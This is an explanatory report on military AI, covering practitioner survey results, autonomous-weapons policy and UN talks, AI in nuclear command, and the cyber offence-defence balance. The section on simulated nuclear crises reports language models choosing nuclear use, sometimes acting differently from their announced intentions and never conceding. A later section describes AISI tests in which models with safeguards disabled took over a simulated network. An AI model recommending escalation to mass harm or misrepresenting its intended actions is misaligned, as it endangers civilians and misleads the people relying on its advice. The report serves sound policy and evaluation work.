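The UN human rights office warned before the November 2026 talks that weapons that hunt people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless governments ban them. Stuart Russell has made a similar argument about small drones. One practitioner in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared autonomous weapons that target people to weapons of mass destruction and said "we don't generally sell WMDs in supermarkets".

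A treaty would bind states but not criminal gangs, which can buy civilian drones and download facial recognition software. The case for a ban therefore rests on preventing mass production. States and large companies can make such weapons by the hundred thousand, and stopping them would keep the cheapest and most reliable models off the black market. The 1997 landmine treaty had a similar effect. It cut legal production and trade, even though armed groups went on making their own mines. But five countries that border Russia have left that treaty since 2025, which shows that a ban can weaken when its members feel threatened. Concern about gangs and terrorists also supports controls on production and exports, which governments could adopt without agreeing on a complete ban.

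### What the practitioners chose

IST asked its 111 practitioners to rank their three greatest concerns about military AI. Decision cycles too fast for human commanders to follow came first, with 62 percent placing them in their top three. Fully autonomous weapons that make the final decision to kill without human authorisation had the second-highest average score. The ranking shows which concerns respondents put ahead of others, not how serious they thought each one was. The leading concern is also broader than autonomous weapons, because it covers decision-support systems such as Maven.

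The survey also asked about red lines, and 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. No proposal outside the nuclear field had nearly as much support.

| Proposed red line | Share of respondents | People, if all 111 answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI starting military actions that could cause escalation between states | 70 percent | 78 |
| Autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent | 74 |
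| Autonomous escalation of an operation | 65 percent | 72 |
| Lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56 percent | 62 |
| AI in mass surveillance | 52 percent | 58 |

None of the five majorities is a consensus. IST's discussion of the key findings shortens the top proposal to "autonomous military action", which sounds much broader than the version in the detailed findings.

The survey does not show that 44 percent of these practitioners oppose a red line on lethal autonomy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents "agreed" with each line, but their chart's heading uses the words "would propose". The chart's format suggests that people picked the lines they wanted from a list. The five percentages and the two nuclear ones (96 and 89) add up to 495, so the average respondent picked about five of the seven lines. Someone who did not pick a line might oppose it, be unsure, find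 the wording too vague or think that current policy already covers it. A question with "support", "oppose" and "unsure" as answers would have separated these people.

The heading also gives the purpose of the red lines as preventing escalation or large-scale harm. Respondents therefore had a reason to leave out mass surveillance if they thought it was wrong but unlikely to start a war, and to leave out autonomous weapons if they objected to them only on moral grounds. Some may also have worried about lethal autonomy without wanting an absolute ban, which would fit its high rank among the concerns and lower rank among the red lines.

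These are mostly the views of officials, not independent specialists. Public opinion is broadly similar. Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the six uses they studied in all nine countries, including China and the United States.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two red lines that the fewest practitioners chose were at the centre of a public dispute early in 2026. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. They write that the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. IST began its survey after the dispute became public, so some answers may have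 been reactions to it.

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument because voters did not elect Anthropic, and a commander cannot rely on software that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a company that thinks its product is too unreliable to choose whom to kill has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is unclear or where the government alone interprets it.

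In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sided with the Pentagon. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and it bars companies from disabling or substantially changing a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

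Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz disagree about the memorandum, mostly over how far to trust the administration and much less over autonomous weapons. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a reasonable way for a government to manage its dependence on AI it cannot build. He thinks the dispute did not settle whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and he wants Congress to do it. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and he approves of the emphasis on human responsibility. But he doubts that this White House will follow its own rules, and he asks how the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

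### Directive 3000.09 and the bills in Congress

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current published version of Directive 3000.09. It replaced the 2012 text, which Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary of defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. It sets design and testing rules meant to make failures rarer and less harmful, and requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use.

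Specialists who have commented on the rewrite mostly accept that the directive needs work. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon when it issued the 2023 version, thinks an update makes sense because technology has moved on and a document meant for officials now has a large public readership. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the definitions but keep their basic structure. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no testing procedures specific to AI, which a rewrite could add. An update could also loosen the rules, and Horowitz stressed that its content is what matters. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been publicly reported.

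Several members of Congress want limits that a defence secretary could not change alone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list three proposals that would put Anthropic's restrictions into federal law: Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, and a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs on human authority over autonomous weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure that would bar the use of AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

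Nguyen would put the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon has issued them, along with the prohibition on unlawful domestic surveillance. Horowitz urges Congress to keep watching the military's use of AI but endorses no particular bill. His earlier argument with Kahn about definitions also applies to the bills, because a badly worded statute would be harder to correct than a directive. Still, a law would give soldiers and suppliers rules that did not change with each administration.

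### The UN talks of 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed a draft of these elements as a fair reflection of where states were converging.

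Pressure for a treaty grew before the convention's review conference in November. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported a joint appeal in which the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said the risks had intensified since their earlier call. In October, 163 of the UN's 193 member states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

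The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Under the convention's rules, consensus means that nobody objects, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

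The members did agree that the expert group will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots said that the delay put civilians at risk. Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable. The group has been asked to produce an agreement for the first time, but the states that blocked a binding one this year can do so again in 2028.

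Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate outside the convention, as the countries that banned landmines did in 1997. They could agree on stricter rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the states whose weapons they most want to limit, probably wouldn't join. Either way, the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A program that only draws up a list for officers to approve falls outside that definition, so even a strong treaty might not have changed how officers used Lavender or Maven.

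## AI in nuclear warning, command and launch decisions

Almost all the practitioners in IST's survey wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But they agreed much less about the steps before a launch in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### The five functions

Nuclear warning begins with satellites that look for the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars later detect the missiles themselves. The American systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. A program might learn to tell a missile from a forest fire, a space launch or sunlight on a cloud.

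Planning means matching weapons to targets and working out routes, and most of it happens in peacetime. AI could rank targets or calculate trajectories. Planners have time to check the results, but an error they miss can stay in a war plan for years, much as the out-of-date entry for the school in Minab stayed in a database.

Communications networks carry orders to submarines, silos and bombers, perhaps while an enemy is jamming or hacking the links. AI could filter out noise and detect intruders.

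James Johnson worries most about AI advising leaders on what is happening, how the enemy may respond and what the options are. Language models such as ChatGPT could take on this function more easily than the others.

Launch authority is the power to order the use of a weapon. A machine with this power could start a nuclear war without human approval.

Little is publicly known about how far AI has entered any of these functions. In 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, by Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, asked professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus whether neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, would be an essential part of American or Chinese NC3 by January 2028. They put the chance at 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. For a "yes", credible public reports also had to confirm it by 2038. The forecasters generally thought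 China more likely than the United States to adopt the technology. One gave China a 70 percent chance of adopting it but only a 15 percent chance of the public finding out, or about 10 percent overall. The same forecaster's figures for the United States were 60 and 35 percent, or 21 percent overall. Because adoption might stay secret, the forecasts are lower than estimates of adoption alone would be.

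### From a false warning to a launch

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alerts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported them as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radars showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

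AI could remove some of the reasons for doubt that Petrov had. An unintended launch might happen like this:

1. Sensors pick up something harmless, or false data that a hacker has planted, and software labels it an attack.
2. The software merges satellite and radar data into one assessment. An officer who sees only "attack, high confidence" does not notice that the radars are blank.
3. The system has been right for years, so the officer hesitates to overrule it.
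4. A missile can cross between continents in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Once staff have prepared a briefing, the leader may have less than ten minutes to decide.
5. The leader fears losing the country's land-based missiles if they stay in their silos.
6. A decision-support system offers several ways to respond, all of which assume that the attack is real.
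7. The leader orders a launch.

This sequence would not violate the rule that 96 percent of IST's respondents supported, because a human makes the decision. But of the 42 respondents who answered the survey's optional nuclear section, 62 percent (26 people) put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. In written answers, respondents most feared an accident, and one warned against "making AI a single point of failure in warning".

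A more accurate system does not remove the problem, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, or about once every three years. If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, one would happen about every 27 years. An officer could then serve a whole career without seeing the system fail, but an alarm on a quiet night would still be 100 times as likely to be false as real.

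In a crisis, the right response could be the opposite. If the chance of an attack that night were one in 1,000, an alarm from the improved system would be ten times more likely to be real than false. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends on how likely war is, which is a political judgement. Software that reports "99 percent confidence" without taking that likelihood into account could badly mislead a leader.

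### How AI could reduce the danger

Supporters of AI in warning systems can answer that people also misread screens, and that fewer false alarms mean fewer chances for a mistake. Whether this makes up for greater trust in the machine depends on how many false alarms AI prevents and how likely each remaining one is to lead to a launch. For example, ten false alarms in a decade, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, produce a total risk of about one in 100. If AI cuts the alarms to one, but people trust it so much that this alarm has a one in 50 chance of causing a launch, the total risk doubles. If that chance is one in 500, the total risk falls by four-fifths. Nobody outside the armed forces can work out which case is closer to reality.

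AI might also give leaders more time by noticing preparations for an attack earlier. Some respondents to IST's survey hoped for this when writing about intelligence analysis in general. In the survey's nuclear section, respondents saw the clearest benefit in checking that countries keep to limits on nuclear weapons. Since New START expired, no treaty has given the United States and Russia the right to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. Software that searches satellite images for new silos, or seismic records for secret tests, could replace a small part of what inspectors did. One respondent thought better monitoring could help countries ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests. The independent specialists in the Hamburg survey of 2021 also expected AI in surveillance and command to be stabilising on balance.

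The main objection is that a program that can count mobile missile launchers for a treaty can also find them for an attack. A state that expects its launchers to be found may hide them better, build more or plan to fire them sooner. Better sensing is reassuring if it shows both sides that no attack is coming, but dangerous if it leads one side to believe, even wrongly, that it could destroy the other's weapons.

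### The argument for automatic retaliation

A small minority of specialists would go further and automate part of the decision to retaliate. In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. They reasoned that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president less time to respond, and that an enemy might hope to kill the president before any order went out.

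The Soviet Union built a similar system in the 1980s, known in the West as the Dead Hand. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership was lost, officers in a bunker could decide whether to order retaliation.

The best argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning. *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of simulated crises, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. Payne finds this troubling for stability in a crisis.

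Opponents reply that submarines already make retaliation very likely, because an enemy cannot easily find them all. They argue that with automation the United States would risk a catastrophic malfunction for little benefit. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. The argument for automation is stronger for a country with few weapons and no safe submarines. Some of IST's respondents therefore worried most about weaker states, which might build their own Dead Hand and have it malfunction.

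It is also unclear what counts as human control when retaliation is automatic. Lowther and McGiffin could say that a human decides, because the president chooses the response beforehand. But most people who want humans to decide probably mean that someone should judge the evidence at the time.

### Where the practitioners' agreement ends

The table shows how agreement in IST's survey weakens as the questions move away from the launch decision.

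| Answer | Share | Asked of |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96 percent | All 111 respondents |
| AI should not autonomously control NC3 systems | 89 percent | All 111 respondents |
| Putting AI into NC3 is concerning | 50 percent | 42 who took the nuclear section |
| Neutral or mixed about putting AI into NC3 | 29 percent | The same 42 |
| Putting AI into NC3 is positive | 21 percent | The same 42 |
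| At least moderately concerned about an arms race in AI for NC3 | 72 percent | The same 42 |
| Arms control should include confidence-building measures on nuclear AI | 72 percent | The same 42 |
| Arms control should include red lines on specific uses | 62 percent | The same 42 |

The second result falls just short of a consensus. In the third, half of the 42 respondents were concerned and only nine were positive. These 42 chose to answer the section, and most were defence or CBRN specialists, which may explain part of the difference between the first two rows and the rest.

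The question about putting AI into NC3 covered all NC3 functions at once, so someone who wanted AI to protect communications but not to issue warnings had to give one answer for both. IST also asked how far respondents would trust current AI with each function. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents trusted it only with protective functions and that trust collapsed for command authority. Almost no respondents thought the US government was ready to manage AI in nuclear systems.

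Several respondents thought they might come to trust a program that follows fixed rules and whose reasoning staff can trace, but not a language model, whose answers there would be no time to check in a crisis. Some wanted to limit AI's role, while others wanted the national laboratories to build more of it.

Support for confidence-building measures was the strongest result on policy. The percentages for that question fit 39 answers better than 42, which would mean that about 28 people supported such measures, slightly fewer than 42 answers would imply. A much smaller share of respondents wanted red lines in arms control (62 percent) than wanted humans to make the launch decision (96 percent). Some may prefer each country to adopt the rule of human launch decisions for itself, perhaps because nobody could check whether a rival was following a treaty.

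Nearly all the respondents had worked for the US government, so the survey cannot show whether independent specialists are equally divided or what Russian, Chinese or Pakistani officers think.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Three studies from 2026 tested what language models recommend or do in a nuclear crisis. Their results varied even more than their designs.

In Payne's study of 21 simulated games, each model played one side in 14 cases, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The widely quoted 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, a category that starts with raised alerts and posturing. Battlefield use of nuclear weapons was less common. Claude used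 them in 12 of its 14 cases, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the deadlines' effect from the story's. None of the models ever made a concession, although they had eight to choose from, ranging from a small gesture to complete surrender.

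The largest of the three studies found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers changed the country and added sentences about the threat to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

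The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question about escalation matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked the same question twice might get different advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not make a model safe.

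The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, so a good adviser might give them different advice.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a fictional country that could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent asked the question in English but specified the reasoning language, the model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent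 when it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese it often mentioned moral costs, which were not in the instructions.

Four of the other models launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and scenario. But Touchent made launching the winning move, told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. The study therefore measures how much restraint a model shows when its instructions give it no reason to hold back, which is very different from a real crisis.

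GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Study | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a single crisis decision | Under 2 percent of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis against another model | 9 of 14 cases |
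| Touchent | Advise a country that could destroy its rival without retaliation | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on language and scenario |

The same model can seem peaceful or reckless depending on the test, so a single percentage for "how often AI goes nuclear" means very little. The experiments show that small changes to a question can change the advice, which is a serious fault in any system that advises a leader. They lack human answers to the same scenarios, so they don't show how a human adviser would have behaved. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite an earlier war game about the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

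Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. With the original two options, some of those answers might have counted as a refusal to cooperate.

Three of the seven people who wrote the study work at CSIS. The other four work at Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers and the Pentagon, so the study is only partly the work of independent experts. The team published its scenarios and the models' answers, so outsiders can check the results. None of the three studies tested the most advanced models of late 2026, and none tested a model inside a real military system, with its own data, instructions and staff.

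### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. India repeated its position at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision.

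The American promise has been broader than most. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, said the country would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. "Informing" could cover warning and advice, but a false warning would still be dangerous if the human trusted it too much.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It set up no inspections and did not cover AI in warning or planning. Russia did not join and regarded the American-Chinese talks as an attempt to impose rules on others, according to *САЩ, Русия и Китай подготвят съвместно ограничение за изкуствения интелект*, an article on the Bulgarian website Pogled.info.

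A UN resolution of December 2025 asked for more, including human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state voted for it, and that objectors said its vague language could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a Russian outlet with a poor reputation for accuracy, but its account fits governments' preference for narrow promises in the rest of the record.

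The leaders of the United States, China and Russia came close to discussing AI in nuclear command in November 2026. Before they met in Shenzhen, officials considered a statement on human control and a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, according to *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, the Korean journalist Choi Heon-gyu's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Russia was wary of formally limiting its military freedom. Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at CSIS, thought the most realistic deal was one on advance notice of missile tests.

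The declaration that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin released on 19 November had four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, according to Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump*. The United States, China and Russia repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the repeated pledge positive but wanted action to follow it.

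The Senate committee's measure of July 2026, if enacted, would put part of the American promise into law by barring AI from launch decisions. But if courts and officials read "decisions" narrowly, AI could still issue the warning, rank the targets and draft the options.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must now turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. Pravda.Ru lists safeguards that experts have suggested, such as cutting launch systems off from networks that run AI, sending intelligence to command centres through one-way links, and requiring two people with physical keys. These measures would make it very hard for a program to launch a missile. But a one-way link would still deliver a false warning, so the people receiving it would also need separate evidence, such as raw radar data, and the authority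 to report that the machine is wrong.

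## Whether AI favours attack or defence in cyber, biological and chemical warfare

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier. Specialists first applied the idea of an offence-defence balance to armies trying to seize land, and they now also apply it to hackers and to people who might spread a disease.

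### Why the balance is hard to measure

The simplest measure of the balance between attack and defence is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Glaser and Kaufmann use such a ratio in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said that the idea had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it.

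Those criticisms are harder to answer for hacking. An army can usually tell whether it has taken a town, but hackers' aims vary more. One may want to read a ministry's email for years, and another may want to shut down a power station for a night. The balance between attack and defence can differ between these aims. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including what each side must spend, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are.

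Spending is an unreliable guide to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Some writers think attackers must have it because defenders spend more, but attacks can be expensive too, and estimates of their cost vary widely. A bank's security budget protects it from every hacker at once, so comparing it with one hacker's budget makes little sense. Differences in skill also make it hard to tell how much a tool contributes, since a good team with an old tool may beat a poor team with a new one.

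### A worked case with ten software flaws

Using a fixed cost ratio also means assuming that scale makes no difference. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this is often wrong. One of their examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, and Germany's war plan exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed it.

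Garfinkel and Dafoe, both then at Oxford University, apply the same reasoning to "zero days", which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each find some at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (10 − D) ÷ 10 usable flaws. The table shows the results when both sides search equally hard.

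| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed any given flaw | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80 percent | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60 percent | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 percent | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20 percent | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 percent | 0 |

If AI doubles the number of flaws each side finds, the effect depends on how many they were finding before. Going from two flaws each to four helps the attacker, whose expected number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 2.4. Going from four to eight lowers it back to 1.6. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect better tools to help attackers when both sides find few of the flaws, and defenders when both sides find most of them. Nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so nobody can tell which row of the table applies to it.

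If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same software flaws, which helps the defenders. If they find exactly the same flaws and the defenders fix them all, the attackers have none left to use. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a prediction that AI will mean more products to defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help companies design safer software.

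The model also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, which many organisations do not. If they repair only half, the attacker can expect 3.75 usable flaws when each side finds five, and 5 when each side finds all ten. In this version, better search tools always help the attacker. They eventually reduce the attacker's total only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. For a hospital that installs updates months late, the speed of repair may therefore matter more than the quality of either side's AI.

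### What cyber practitioners expect

In IST's survey, 42 respondents, most of them cybersecurity experts, took the optional section on cyber operations. Of these, 88 percent (37 people) expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57 percent (24 people) expected it to shift the balance towards attackers. If all 42 answered both questions, at least 19 gave both answers.

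Both answers can be true, because the first is about how much defenders will improve and the second is about whether attackers or defenders will improve more. Suppose a security team can stop 100 attacks a week and faces 110, so 10 get through. AI then doubles the number the team can stop to 200, but attackers now launch 250, so 50 get through, five times as many as before.

About seven in ten respondents put attacks that move faster than defenders can respond among their top three challenges, and nearly as many chose attackers needing less skill. In written comments, respondents worried less about new kinds of attack than about AI exploiting weaknesses that organisations already have. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote one respondent who expects AI to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations".

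AI may also help some defenders more than others, so a large bank could become safer while a rural water company becomes easier to attack. Several respondents hoped that AI would help small, overworked operators keep up, while others expected it to widen the gap between rich companies and the rest. One respondent named water, rural power and municipal systems as the targets at highest risk.

Defenders also have less freedom to automate. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the obstacle to automation is usually organisational politics more than technology. An attacker loses little if a program crashes the victim's computers, but a company that lets a program block suspicious activity may shut down its own business. The NCSC therefore recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as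 advising a human. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up.

Timing could be another explanation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the balance will favour attackers "first", which implies that defenders may catch up. Their chart's heading includes no time period, so some respondents may have been thinking of a permanent change.

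The 57 percent is a majority but well short of a consensus. With 42 respondents, chance could shift it by about 15 points either way, and the respondents chose to take the section. They agreed much more on two other questions. Nine in ten called AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a high or critical risk, and 93 percent (39 people) wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. They disagreed on which kind, and the most popular option, federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, had 36 percent support.

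These are again mostly the views of practitioners. Andrew Lohn, an independent specialist, found no single answer when he studied the question.

### Forecasts of cybercrime and major accidents

In May and June 2026 LEAP asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute published.

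| AI progress to 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress thus adds about 52 percent to the forecast losses in 2031. Experts also saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, which is more than the median forecast even for rapid progress. The median expert therefore expects AI to keep cybercrime growing, but not explosively.

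Reported losses are also an imperfect measure of the balance in cyber warfare. Many forecasters thought deception would drive the increase, through faked voices and videos and messages tailored to each victim. Such fraud can succeed without anyone breaking into a computer. The figures may also leave out spying and sabotage by states. Still, forecasters who predicted high losses agreed with IST's respondents that attackers have the advantage because old systems and human habits are hard to change.

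LEAP's median expert also thought a major AI-driven harm (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) was more likely than not by 2050. If one does happen, experts gave it an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Forecasters ranked cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the most likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

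The ranking covers accidents as well as attacks. An electricity company that uses AI to defend its network could cause a blackout if the software makes a mistake, and a comparison of attackers with defenders would leave out that harm. The categories also overlap, since a state that used AI to attack a power grid could count under cyberattacks, military systems or deliberate use as a weapon.

### What tests and attacks have shown since

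The best evidence on attackers' abilities is newer than either survey. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI says it had stronger protection than the small, weakly defended network in its previous headline test, which a model first completed in April, and no deliberately planted way in.

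OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, an amount even a petty criminal could afford.

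The test made the models' task easier than a real attack in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection but no security team watching it.
- One of the usual protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
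- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

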